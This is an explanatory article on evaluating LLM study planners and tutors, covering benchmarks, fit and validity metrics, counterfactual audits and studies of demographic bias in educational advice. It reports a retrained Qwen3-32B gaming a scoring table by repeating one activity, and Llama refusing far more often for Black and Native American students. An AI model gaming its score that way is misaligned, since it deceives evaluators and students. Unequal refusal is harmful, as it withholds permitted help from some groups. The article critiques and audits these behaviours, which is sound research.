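A planner could tell every student in a class to read the same textbook from start to finish. That path would be valid, but Student A would spend weeks on vectors she does not need, and a classmate who already knew half the book would have to repeat it. Limiting the planner to admissible next steps, the standard in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, would spare the classmate the repetition. It would not help Student A, because vector decomposition is an admissible next step for her.

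A plan fits a student if it takes account of her goal, what she has mastered and how her work is going, which her score may not show. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two students who both score 3 out of 10 in the same algebra session. Leo has slowed down, failed one problem five times and changed nothing after opening a hint. Tom has improved from 0 out of 10 on the same items, uses hints on his own and corrects his own mistakes. Leo needs guided help, while Tom is already improving and easier work would only interrupt his progress.

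### Three tests of a path

*PersonaPath*, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, scores validity and fit separately. It uses 2,000 synthetic students, half at school and half at university, and a curriculum of 347 Chinese textbooks with 1,751 units and 4,092 concepts. Each student has a goal, a current grade, mastery figures and a type (low-, average- or high-performing). The LLM chooses a textbook and then a concept, and simulated learning updates the mastery figure before the next choice.

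Each finished path faces three tests:

- **Validity:** no concept comes before its prerequisites, and the LLM has invented nothing.
- **Adaptivity:** the choices suit the student's type and experience, and their difficulty stays close to her mastery.
- **Efficiency:** she reaches the target within a step limit, and her average gain over five steps never drops below a minimum.

A path gets a final pass only if it passes all three. The difficulty part of the adaptivity test uses a measure called Cog-Gap:

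Cog-Gap = (1/n) Σ |Mₜ[u] − D(aₜ)|

Here n is the number of concepts chosen, and M and D are mastery and difficulty, as in the benchmark's update formula. Both M and D run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0 is a perfect match. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the LLM keeps choosing very easy work for an average-performing primary pupil. The table compares its choices with the better ones they suggest.

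| Step | Mastery | Difficulty chosen | Gap | Better difficulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Division | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 2. Division | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 3. Calendar | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | | 0.38 |

A small gap does not guarantee a good plan. The division unit also contains word problems with a difficulty of 0.4. Choosing them at step 1 would have cut the gap to 0.13, so they score better on Cog-Gap at that step. But in another of the paper's examples, which illustrates inefficiency, the pupil works on these same word problems, gains less than 0.01 from each attempt and takes 15 steps to finish a unit that would have taken two with easier exercises.

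### Valid paths that do not fit

Liu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ran most of the models with both an ordinary prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of paths that passed each test.

| Model and prompt | Validity, school | Adaptivity, school | Efficiency, school | Final pass, school | Final pass, university |
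|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, ordinary | 90.9 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, step by step | 70.8 | 44.7 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary | 63.5 | 21.9 | 48.9 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, step by step | 55.8 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 20.8 | 5.5 |
| InnoSpark-7B, ordinary | 41.1 | 11.8 | 23.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote valid paths for nine school students in ten, but fewer than half of its paths fitted the student (adaptivity). InnoSpark, a model trained specially for education, scored lower on adaptivity than on any other measure. At university level, DeepSeek's adaptivity hardly changed (42.5 per cent), but its validity dropped to 57.9 per cent and its efficiency to 51.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less university material and that the longer chains of prerequisites were harder to follow.

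The low adaptivity scores are surprising because the prompt gave the models a rule for choosing concepts. An average student should get the concept whose difficulty is closest to her current mastery, a weaker student a slightly easier one, and a stronger student a slightly harder one. A few lines of code could follow the rule for average students without error. The step-by-step prompt also included an instruction to compare the difficulties before choosing, which doubled Qwen3-30B's adaptivity. Many of the failures may therefore come from comparing numbers carelessly rather than from poor judgment about teaching.

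The test may also limit the scores. Four models of very different sizes all scored between 43.4 and 44.7 per cent, which might mean that some units contain no concept of the right difficulty. A program that always picks the closest concept would show how high a score is possible, but the results don't include one. The definition of the test also omits how large a gap makes a path fail.

These figures are a poor guide to how well a current product would perform. All ten models are well behind the best of December 2026. The curriculum is Chinese, which may partly explain why two Llama models almost never passed. The students are simulated with formulas in which mastery can only rise, even after a failed exercise. Two educators rated 100 of the student profiles as plausible, but nobody has checked whether a path that passes helps a real student more than one that fails.

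### What happens when the information changes

A developer can learn more from the comparisons within a single model, because the curriculum and the simulation stay the same. Liu and colleagues removed the mastery figures, added irrelevant textbooks to the list of choices, and had the model write the whole path at once instead of choosing step by step. The results below are for Qwen3-30B with the step-by-step reasoning prompt.

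| Percentage passing | Validity, school | Adaptivity, school | Efficiency, school | Final pass, school | Adaptivity, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, one choice at a time | 70.8 | 44.7 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 33.5 |
| No mastery figures | 67.8 | 18.6 | 53.0 | 8.5 | 32.3 |
| Irrelevant textbooks added | 15.9 | 25.4 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 36.3 |
| Whole path at once | 84.4 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 23.3 |

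Without mastery figures, the model still put school topics in a sensible order but lost more than half of its adaptivity. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, which asked for "moderate" difficulty because there was no figure to match. At university level, removing the figures made almost no difference. Only the school results therefore support the claim that a planner needs detailed mastery data, and a university should test whether its planner uses the data.

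Irrelevant textbooks reduced validity the most. A planner that searches a large library will often receive such material, so filtering by subject before the list reaches the LLM is an easy precaution. Unexpectedly, the extra textbooks raised adaptivity at university level, from 33.5 to 36.3 per cent for this model and from 24.2 to 43.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Presumably the models were choosing concepts of suitable difficulty from the wrong books, and an adaptivity score means little when the path is not valid.

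Writing the whole path at once had the opposite effect. Validity rose because the model could lay out a standard sequence, but the model could not respond to what the student learned along the way. A product that writes a term's plan on the first day has the same weakness unless it revises the plan after each result. Liu and colleagues did not test a mixed design in which the model drafts a full path and then reconsiders each step.

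They also tried retrieval on the small Qwen3-4B model, adding the three most relevant passages from the curriculum to its prompt. Validity rose from 39.7 to 73.8 per cent and adaptivity from 12.5 to 19.3 per cent, but efficiency fell from 25.8 to 18.4 per cent. The final pass rate barely changed, going from 3.2 to 2.9 per cent. A vendor could therefore mislead buyers by reporting only the gain in validity, since retrieval did not give more students a plan that worked. Asking the same model to reason in steps, without retrieval, raised its final pass rate to 20.8 per cent.

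### Comparing a model with two instructors

Difficulty is only one part of fit. Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) looked at motivation and study habits instead in *Learning Context Matters*. They created 50 synthetic calculus students with the same learning objective, using published statistics from a questionnaire on how students learn. One student, for example, believes that effort improves results but gets anxious in exams and gives up on dull material.

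GPT-5.2 had to choose the five most important teaching strategies for each student from a list of 22 that included worked examples, goal setting and regular check-ins. It answered 100 times with only the learning objective and 100 times with the student's profile as well. Two calculus instructors also chose strategies, and the researchers combined their choices into a reference plan. Choosing how to teach differs from planning what to teach next, but both require interpreting the same kind of profile.

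Hatchett and colleagues compared plans using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of choices that go to strategy a in each plan. The distance is 0 for identical plans and 1 for plans with no strategies in common. Adding the profile brought GPT-5.2's plans closer to the instructors' for all 50 students, and by at least 10 per cent for more than half. The model chose goal setting more often and relied less on worked examples and guided practice. Its plans still put much less emphasis on the student, relative to the content, than the instructors' did.

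The instructors are not a firm standard, however, because they agreed on an average of only 2.13 of their five strategies. Two people choosing at random from 22 strategies would agree on 1.14 on average, so the instructors shared some judgment but differed on more than half of their choices. Their plans for a typical trait were 0.57 apart on the distance scale (1 − 2.13/5). No model could match both of them, and a third instructor's plan might also have been some distance from their combined plan.

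The instructors also had a different task. They chose strategies for one trait at a time, such as exam anxiety, while GPT-5.2 had to plan for a whole student with a calculus objective. This may account for some of the gap, since someone who hears only about a student's anxiety will naturally choose strategies that address it. The improvement from adding the profile is more convincing than the remaining gap with the instructors, because both sets of GPT-5.2's answers were compared with the same reference.

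Comparing models with experts can still be useful when the experts disagree. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), people and models diagnosed why students went wrong in maths tutoring conversations. On this narrower question, three recent models matched the final human consensus (kappa 0.52 to 0.60) about as closely as two human raters initially matched each other (0.59). But the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so when a panel of LLMs unanimously approves a plan, they may just be making the same mistake.

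### Facts that models ignore or overuse

Hatchett and colleagues also tested which facts about a student affected GPT-5.2's choices. They wrote a profile with 15 traits from the questionnaire and 8 irrelevant ones, such as having two siblings. Then they removed one trait at a time and measured how much the model's choices changed.

Most of the irrelevant traits had little effect, and several relevant ones had a strong effect, including the student's belief that effort pays off and her ability to manage her own study. But two traits that the instructors considered important, critical thinking and the use of repetition to memorise material, also had little effect. A preference for printed books and an interest in crossword puzzles had a noticeable effect. Across all 23 traits, the correlation between the instructors' ratings of relevance and the effect on the model was only 0.11.

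That figure is less damning than it looks. With only 23 traits, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Hatchett and colleagues also counted a trait as influential if its effect was above the median, so about half the traits would qualify however small their effects were. Random variation in the model's answers would also make removing any trait seem to have some effect.

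Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tried to allow for this random variation. Theirs is the experiment that Hooshyar and colleagues describe. They took its 75 situations from sessions in which children solved equations in a tutoring program while a parent helped, and prompted LLMs to suggest what the parent should say in each one. They also made five altered copies of each prompt, removing in turn the child's correct steps, the wrong steps, the program's suggested next step, the skills involved and the hints shown. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o gave 1,350 replies in all.

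Borchers and Shou converted the replies to vectors and measured how far each deletion moved them. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and deletion produced a statistically significant change, which was in Llama 3 70B's replies when the child's wrong steps were missing. But 15 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

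The test was also too strict to show that the models ignored everything else. To estimate chance variation, Borchers and Shou shuffled the original and altered replies together, which mostly paired replies about different equations. A deletion therefore counted as having an effect only if it changed the reply about as much as switching to another child's problem would. Running each unchanged prompt twice would have given a fairer baseline. The models may also have been able to infer some of the deleted facts from the rest of the prompt, since a hint and a suggested next step often point to the same move. The study is weak evidence about the three models, all now old, but deleting one fact at a time remains a good way to test a planner.

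### Newer models, and a score that made plans worse

Tests of more recent models also find that knowing what to do for a student and continuing to adjust as the student learns are different abilities. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on single teaching decisions, such as what to do for Leo and Tom, and on whole conversations with simulated students. The models averaged 0.893 on the decisions, while the best score on the conversations was 0.773, by Claude Opus 4.8. The two parts are scored differently, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The rankings are more informative, because some models placed very differently on the two parts. GPT-5.5 tied for fourth on decisions but came sixteenth on conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifteenth on decisions and second on conversations.

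Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, came closer to testing path planning. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to design sequences of five activities for 2,000 synthetic students. For each activity, the model answered five questions, such as how much support to give, by choosing one of four options. A scoring table based on learning theory rated every choice from −1 to 1. The model beat random choice on all five questions, but only by 0.04 for support and 0.06 for the type of task.

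Part of this weakness came from the test. The score for the type of task depended on how far the student had progressed, but the written profiles barely conveyed this, and neither Gemini nor a simple text classifier could infer a student's progress from them. Human ratings did not match the table's scores either. Thirty-one graduate students with education degrees gave the 30 lowest-scoring plans an average of 4.46 out of 5 and the 8 highest-scoring plans 4.39. Nine in ten ratings were 4 or 5, so either the table measured the wrong thing or the raters scored too generously to reveal a difference.

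The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to score higher on the scoring table. For the 30 weakest cases, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the raters' average fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The trained model had learned to make the same choices for all five activities. The table scored each activity separately against a fixed description of the student, so repeating the best single activity five times gave the highest possible score. The model also chose the same type of task, repeated practice, for all 200 students it had not seen in training. Its explanations had become generic too, which probably accounts for some of the fall in ratings.

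Cog-Gap avoids part of this problem because it uses the student's updated mastery at each step. But it still averages separate steps, so it cannot detect a plan that repeats itself or makes no progress toward the learning goal. Before training a model on any such score, developers should check what a plan with a perfect score would contain.

### Changing one fact at a time

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend measuring adaptation with pairs of cases that differ in one condition. A school can do this with any planner that accepts a written profile, checking that the plan changes in the expected way when one relevant fact changes and stays the same when one irrelevant fact does.

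Suppose Student A has mastered vector coordinates but not slope, the mastery threshold is 0.95, and her goal is to learn line equations. The map already determines how most changes to these details should affect her plan.

| Change to Student A's record | Expected next step |
|---|---|
| None | Slope |
| Goal changes to understanding vectors | Vector decomposition |
| Mastery of slope rises from 0.50 to 0.97 | Line equations |
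| Mastery of vector coordinates falls from 0.97 to 0.40 | Vector coordinates |
| Mastery of slope rises from 0.50 to 0.55 | Slope |
| A note adds that she has two siblings | Slope |
| A note adds that she prefers printed books | Slope, perhaps in a different format |

The fifth row matters because even a relevant fact can change too little to affect the plan. A planner that redirects her after every small change in her estimate is unstable rather than adaptive. The last row shows that relevance depends on the decision, since her preference for print may affect which material she gets but not which topic comes next. Names and other demographic cues need a separate, larger audit.

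Testers should write down the expected step before running the planner, because almost any change looks reasonable afterwards. When the expected step can't be determined from the map, as with exam anxiety or a dislike of dull material, two teachers should decide separately what ought to change. Hatchett and colleagues' instructors often disagreed, so it is safer to keep only the cases on which both teachers give the same answer. When testers change a fact that appears in several places, such as a profile, an answer log and a chat history, they have to change it in all of them.

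Testers also need to run the planner repeatedly on the unchanged record. Suppose it chooses slope in 18 of 20 runs and decomposition in the other two. After testers add the siblings, it chooses slope 17 times and decomposition three times. The total variation distance is ½ (|0.90 − 0.85| + |0.10 − 0.15|) = 0.05. Two batches of 20 runs on the unchanged record would typically differ by about 0.08, so there is no sign that adding the siblings affected the choice. If changing the goal to vectors produces slope four times and decomposition 16 times, the distance from the original runs is 0.70. The planner is clearly using the goal, although it still chooses slope, the wrong step, in a fifth of runs.

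One student is not enough to judge a planner. If testers make one relevant change to the profile of each of 100 different students and the planner responds correctly to 90, its true success rate is estimated at roughly 83 to 94 per cent. Testers should report results for relevant and irrelevant changes separately, because a planner that ignores the student will pass every test in which only an irrelevant fact changes. Scoring a fixed textbook order on the same cases shows how many points a planner can get without using the profile.

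The test should also cover what happens after the first step. Testers can give one copy of a student a run of right answers and another copy repeated failures, then compare the next five steps. If the paths stay identical, the planner is not using the results. If every step in a path offers the same kind of activity at the same level, the planner may have the fault that the graduate students noticed in the retrained Qwen model.

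Code can check most of these results by comparing the chosen step with the expected one. Using an LLM to grade the rest is risky. *PersEvalBench* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human annotators on whether a reply had used information about a person appropriately. The judges were unreliable, especially when the reply had ignored information it should have used. They often mistook this error for using information that did not apply. An LLM judge could therefore miss that a planner never reads Student A's goal, but a teacher who compared her plan with Student B's would notice that they were the same.

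## Testing whether a student's background changes the plan

A counterfactual audit changes only a student's stated or implied background and compares the resulting plans. Suppose a planner receives Student A's record twice, once under the name Claire and once under the name Keisha, and recommends slope to Claire and a review of coordinates to Keisha. The name may have changed the plan, or the difference may be random, since LLMs often give different answers to identical prompts. The audit therefore repeats the comparison enough times to distinguish these explanations.

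The audit checks whether similar students get similar plans, which is only one of the two meanings of fairness. It cannot detect an error in a student's record. For example, Student C's estimate for vectors is too low because she misread the questions, and the planner would hold her back whatever name was on her record.

### How to run the audit

1. Fix the academic record. Choose a varied set of students, including some with almost no history, and keep each one's goal, answers, mastery estimates and course materials the same in every version.
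2. Vary one demographic cue, meaning anything in the input that states or hints at a student's group. It can be a label such as "low-income", a name or a first language. Use ten or more names for each group, because any single name may also suggest an age, a religion or a social class.
3. Add two controls. One version has no cue at all. Another swaps the name for a different one from the same group, which shows how much an arbitrary change of name affects the plan.
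4. Run every version several times, in random order and in a fresh session each time, so that nothing carries over.
5. Compare the level, pace, content and tone of the plans. Level is the difficulty of the work or track, pace is the time allowed to reach the goal, and content is the choice of topics. For tone, people who cannot see the name or label rate how encouraging or critical each plan is.
6. Count refusals and unreadable answers as results. A planner that refuses to help one group more often is treating that group differently.
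7. Correct for the number of comparisons, and report the size of every difference with its margin of error, including differences near zero.

Testers should audit the finished product rather than the model alone. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) point out in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies, that bias can also enter through the design of the inputs and how people interpret the outputs.

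The correction matters because audits make so many comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Five groups and four outcomes make 20. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 per cent level by the number of comparisons, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0025. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if background had no effect.)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and aims to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of the differences it flags. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which p ≤ 0.05 × k/m. Every comparison up to that rank counts as significant. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant, whereas only the first would be under Bonferroni.

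### How many plans to compare

The number of plans depends on the smallest difference worth finding. If d is that difference in SDs, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

independent outputs. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a difference of 0.2 SD, n is about 390. Halving the difference to 0.1 SD raises it to about 1,570. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises the 390 to about 750.

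For the outputs to be independent, they need to come from different student records. Running the planner 390 times on Student A's record under each name would show precisely how it treats Student A, but very little about how it treats anyone else.

A paired design gives the planner both versions of each record and analyses the difference within each pair. This removes the variation between students, which is often large. The number of pairs needed is about 390 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results for the two versions. This is about 196 pairs if ρ is 0.5 and about 79 if ρ is 0.8. A pilot with about 30 records will give a rough value of ρ.

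### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes a small audit of this kind, Common Sense Media's test of AI assistants for teachers. The testers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini to write behaviour intervention plans, which set out how adults should respond to a student's conduct, for a student who struggled with reading and acted aggressively. They ran the prompt 50 times with names that suggested a white student and 50 times with names that suggested a Black student, half of them male and half female.

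For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, non-escalating responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended immediate responses to aggression, with reinforcement for desired behaviour. For Kareem, it recommended only defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours.

Google and MagicSchool replied that they could not reproduce the result. Google still switched off the Classroom shortcut for generating these plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter students' names.

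The companies' failure to reproduce the result is weak evidence against it. A test with 50 plans in each group has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 0.56 SD or more. It would detect a true difference of 0.2 SD only about 17 per cent of the time, so a company could easily miss one that small. But searching 100 plans for differences in wording also makes it easy to find a pattern by chance, and neither Chalkbeat nor *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports an effect size. The test is a good reason to audit such tools, but it doesn't reliably show how biased they were.

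Common Sense Media (2025) advises schools not to use AI at all for behaviour plans or individualised education programmes. One reason is that the tools lack the comprehensive information about a student that these documents require, which would be a problem even if the bias turned out to be small.

### When the model knows only a label

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, an early study that later audits cite, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with 27 labels for race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They focused on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

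In the ranking task, the model received several explanations of one subject, written at different levels, and chose the best one for a student described by a label, such as "a low-income student". The materials included 3,555 news stories at three levels and sets of maths problems at five. The result for each label was the average level chosen. In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanation, and three readability formulas estimated the text's American school grade level.

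The same model could show opposite patterns on the two tasks. When GPT-4o chose among news stories, it gave female students easier versions than male students, and disabled students harder versions than able-bodied ones. When it wrote explanations, the pattern for disability reversed and the one for sex was mixed. A vendor that finds a planner selects exercises fairly therefore can't assume that it also writes them fairly.

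Some of the written explanations differed in content as well as level. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student by comparing them to friends trading apples and oranges, and to a high-income student by referring to international business. All three main models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. Llama refused to choose for more than 90 per cent of prompts about Black or Native American students, and for fewer than 20 per cent of prompts about any other group. Weissburg and colleagues removed the refusals before calculating their scores, so the scores don't reflect what may be the clearest unequal treatment in the study.

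### Two bias scores that ignore the size of the bias

Weissburg and colleagues summarise the differences with two scores. Both start from a normalised value for each group:

Z = (group's mean − average of the group means) / SD of the group means

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average absolute value of Z. Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the highest Z minus the lowest.

| | Group means | SD of the means | Z values | MAB | MDB |
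|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.816 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Planner 2 | 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 | 0.00816 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

Planner 1 puts one group two levels above another, while Planner 2 treats all three groups almost identically. They get the same scores because the formula divides each planner's differences by their spread. With only two groups, MAB is always 1 and MDB is always 2 unless the means are exactly equal.

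The scores therefore measure how evenly the groups are spaced, not how far apart they are. They can't support the paper's conclusions that bias was highest for income and lowest for sex and race, or that the leading models were similarly biased. The significance tests don't show how large the differences are either, because with thousands of news stories even a tiny difference will be significant.

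The main text reports no raw gaps between demographic groups, but the appendix gives each subgroup's mean and SD with the plots of the individual experiments. Multiplying a Z value by that SD converts it back into levels or school grades. An MDB of 2.45 becomes two levels for Planner 1 and 0.02 for Planner 2. An audit report should give these raw differences first.

Another limit is that the models had to estimate a student's abilities from the label alone, without any academic information. This resembles a planner's first contact with a new student, but not later contact after many interactions.

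### How a fuller record changes the bias

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving a model more information in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*. They asked six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner 3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5) to act as an experienced American school counsellor and make decisions about course placement, college, gifted programmes, discipline and six other matters.

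Each case described either "a student" or one of 14 labelled students: eight combinations of race and gender, four social classes, first-generation students and students from immigrant families. The information ranged from the label alone, through vague remarks such as "hardworking and engaged", to figures such as a grade average of 2.8 and 88 per cent attendance. With ten versions of every case and three questions about each, the study collected 243,000 answers. Each answer was one of four options, scored from 1 to 4.

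Adamczyk and colleagues subtracted the average for "a student" from the average for each labelled group. Of the 756 differences, 111 (14.7 per cent) were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Class had the most consistent effect. The table gives some of the largest differences across all six models when the label was the only information.

| Decision | Students | Difference from "a student" |
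|---|---|---|
| Plans after graduation | Low-income | −0.59 |
| Plans after graduation | Affluent | +0.39 |
| College advice | Low-income | −0.42 |
| College advice | Affluent | +0.47 |
| College advice | African American girls | +0.37 |
| College advice | Asian girls | +0.36 |
| Gifted programme | Immigrant | −0.34 |

The graduation planning score combines three questions about the student's future career, potential and chances of success. The gap between affluent and low-income students was nearly a whole point on the four-point scale. Models also placed affluent students in advanced courses more often. Some racial differences went against familiar human prejudices, such as the higher ratings for African American girls.

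Most of these differences shrank when the student's description included figures. The average size of the class differences fell from 0.31 with a label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance, and that of the racial differences from 0.15 to 0.06. Across all groups, the average difference was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures.

Part of that last drop comes from having any label at all. When the description was vague and negative, every racial group, including white students, got higher ratings than "a student" with no label. African American boys gained 0.56 points in gifted identification, and Asian girls gained 0.62 in graduation planning. If every group gains about half a point, the groups are still roughly equal. An audit that compares each group only with an unlabelled student can mistake this effect for bias between groups, so it should also compare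 the groups directly.

More information about a student did not always reduce the bias. One question asked whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the student's description contained vague praise, the models' answers put more blame on immigrant students than on the unlabelled student (a difference of −0.25). When it gave average grades and attendance, the answers put less blame on immigrant students (+0.30).

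The models also differed. Grok had the widest class gaps. With concrete figures, the other models' differences moved towards zero, but DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average. GPT-5.2 had the smallest differences, and only one of its 14 group averages, the one for working-class students, differed significantly from the unlabelled student's. That is encouraging, but each average combines several kinds of decision, so opposite differences may cancel out. For any one decision at one level of information, each model gave only 30 answers per group, which is too few to rule out a modest bias.

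A planner should collect academic evidence before making a recommendation. New students are most at risk of having their background affect the plan, because the planner has little other information about them. A short diagnostic quiz would provide better evidence than a name or postcode.

### How tutors respond to the same cues

A label can also affect the help a student gets after the planner has chosen a topic. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five LLM tutors teach maths, physics and chemistry to a simulated student who struggled and lacked motivation. The tutor's prompt contained one of nine labels for gender, immigration, first language or family income. The student's prompt never changed, so there was no academic reason for the tutoring to vary with the label.

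An LLM judge scored whether the tutor recognised mistakes, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with something to do and corrected her gently. Its labels closely matched those of three researchers on 180 sample turns. Four other measures, such as the length of the tutor's replies, came directly from the transcripts.

Zhao and colleagues paired the conversations about each question and measured the difference with a rank-biserial correlation, r. They ranked the differences by size, then added up the ranks of those that favoured one group (W₊) and the other (W₋):

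r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

If three questions gave differences of +3, +1 and −2, their ranks would be 3, 1 and 2. W₊ would be 4, W₋ would be 2, and r would be 0.33. An r of 0 means no overall tendency, and Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 or more in either direction as meaningful. The table gives the average size of r over the five judged measures for each of the 12 combinations of subject and label type.

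| Tutor | Combinations at 0.10 or above | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 12 | 0.102 (first language, chemistry) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 of 12 | 0.187 (gender, physics) |
| TutorRL 7B | 6 of 12 | 0.177 (first language, chemistry) |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 of 12 | 0.281 (first language, physics) |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 of 12 | 0.206 (first language, physics) |

The smaller values are hard to distinguish from chance, because an average of absolute values is never zero in practice, even with no bias. By chance alone, it would be about 0.03 for the 907 maths questions that most of the tutors answered and 0.04 for the 500 questions in each science. GPT-5-mini answered only 272 maths questions and 150 in each science, so its science figures would average about 0.08 by chance. These are minimum values, because they assume that no pair of conversations got the same score.

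In Zhao and colleagues' detailed results, the margin of error on each side is 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of r, up to a limit of 0.28, whether the tutor answered 907 questions or 150. The paper describes these margins as bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, but real resampling would give wider intervals for smaller samples. Until someone recalculates the intervals from the study's data, the count of "fairness violations" based on them deserves little weight.

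Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration cues produce larger gaps than gender and income. Averaging their figures over all tutors and subjects gives 0.120 for first language, 0.102 for income, 0.097 for immigration and 0.084 for gender. The conclusion therefore holds for language, but the average gap for immigration is smaller than for income, and the evidence on immigration comes mostly from one tutor, DeepSeek-R1. The results don't show which students got the worse teaching, because the paper reports each comparison as group A against group B without naming the groups.

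A further experiment replaced the labels with names, using Michael and Jessica to suggest Western students and Wei and Ji-Yoon to suggest Asian ones. In physics, the average size of r across the tutors was 0.142, about twice that in the other subjects. Llama, the most consistent tutor when the prompt stated the label, reached 0.205 when both the gender and the ethnicity of the name changed. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name, so the experiment cannot separate a reaction to Asian students from a reaction to the name Wei.

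### Advice on courses and universities

Bad advice about a course or university is harder to correct than a badly chosen exercise, but the research on bias in such advice mostly covers old or small models.

In *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, Zheng (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of high-school students and asked it to recommend college subjects. An average Asian student was three times as likely as an average African American student to get a recommendation in science, technology, engineering or maths. Among students at the 50th percentile for test scores, an LGBTQ+ student was half as likely as a male student to get one. The second comparison is hard to interpret because many LGBTQ+ students are male.

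Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to recommend master's programmes to 360 invented students. The students represented 40 countries, three economic classes and three genders, and wanted universities where they had a good chance of acceptance. Depending on the model, 52 to 80 per cent of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom.

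The reputation score below is 1 for the top university in an international ranking and 0 for any university that is unranked or ranked 1,200th or lower.

| Average reputation score | High class | Moderate class | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

If each score came from a single university, Mistral's scores would correspond to a university ranked about 44th for the richest students and 513th for the poorest. The students differed in their finances, and the prompt gave no grades. Money affects which universities a student can afford, but a useful adviser would mention scholarships before dropping the better universities from the list.

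Gender also affected which programmes the models recommended. Shailya and colleagues scored how well the recommended programmes matched each student's subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's recommendations scored 0.79 for men, 0.69 for women and 0.63 for transgender students. When the prompt stated that the student had an engineering background and an excellent record, the models still suggested many social policy programmes to women and transgender students. This result is more troubling than the others because the models only partly used the relevant academic information in the prompt.

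The same paper shows how hard it is to define a fair recommendation. Its accessibility score is e^(−λd), where d is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's. The value of λ is ten times higher for low-class students than for high-class ones, so a university 6,000 kilometres away scores 0.55 for a high-class student and 0.002 for a low-class one. A planner could raise its score by recommending universities nearer home to low-class students, which resembles what Shailya and colleagues criticise as "digital gatekeeping".

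### When a different plan is the right one

Giving students identical plans is not always fair, as Student C's case showed. The law may require some adjustments for language or disability, and an audit that counted every difference as bias would penalise planners for making them.

Weissburg and colleagues raise this problem without solving it. They note that students, especially those from marginalised groups, tend to do better with a teacher they can relate to, and that nobody has drawn a clear line between relating to a student and stereotyping her. Zhao and colleagues' results for first language are ambiguous in the same way. A tutor might help a student new to English by explaining physics in shorter sentences, but it would not help her by overlooking more of her mistakes.

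A workable rule is that background information may change how a student accesses the material but not what she is expected to learn. Any adjustment should also be based on a stated or tested need rather than a group label, since many students whose first language is Spanish read English well. Testers can write down in advance what each change to Student A's record should be allowed to affect.

| Added to the record | May change | Should stay the same |
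|---|---|---|
| A different name | Nothing | The whole plan |
| First language is Spanish | An offer of Spanish materials | Topic, level and deadline |
| Has asked for instructions in Spanish | The language of the instructions | Topic and level |
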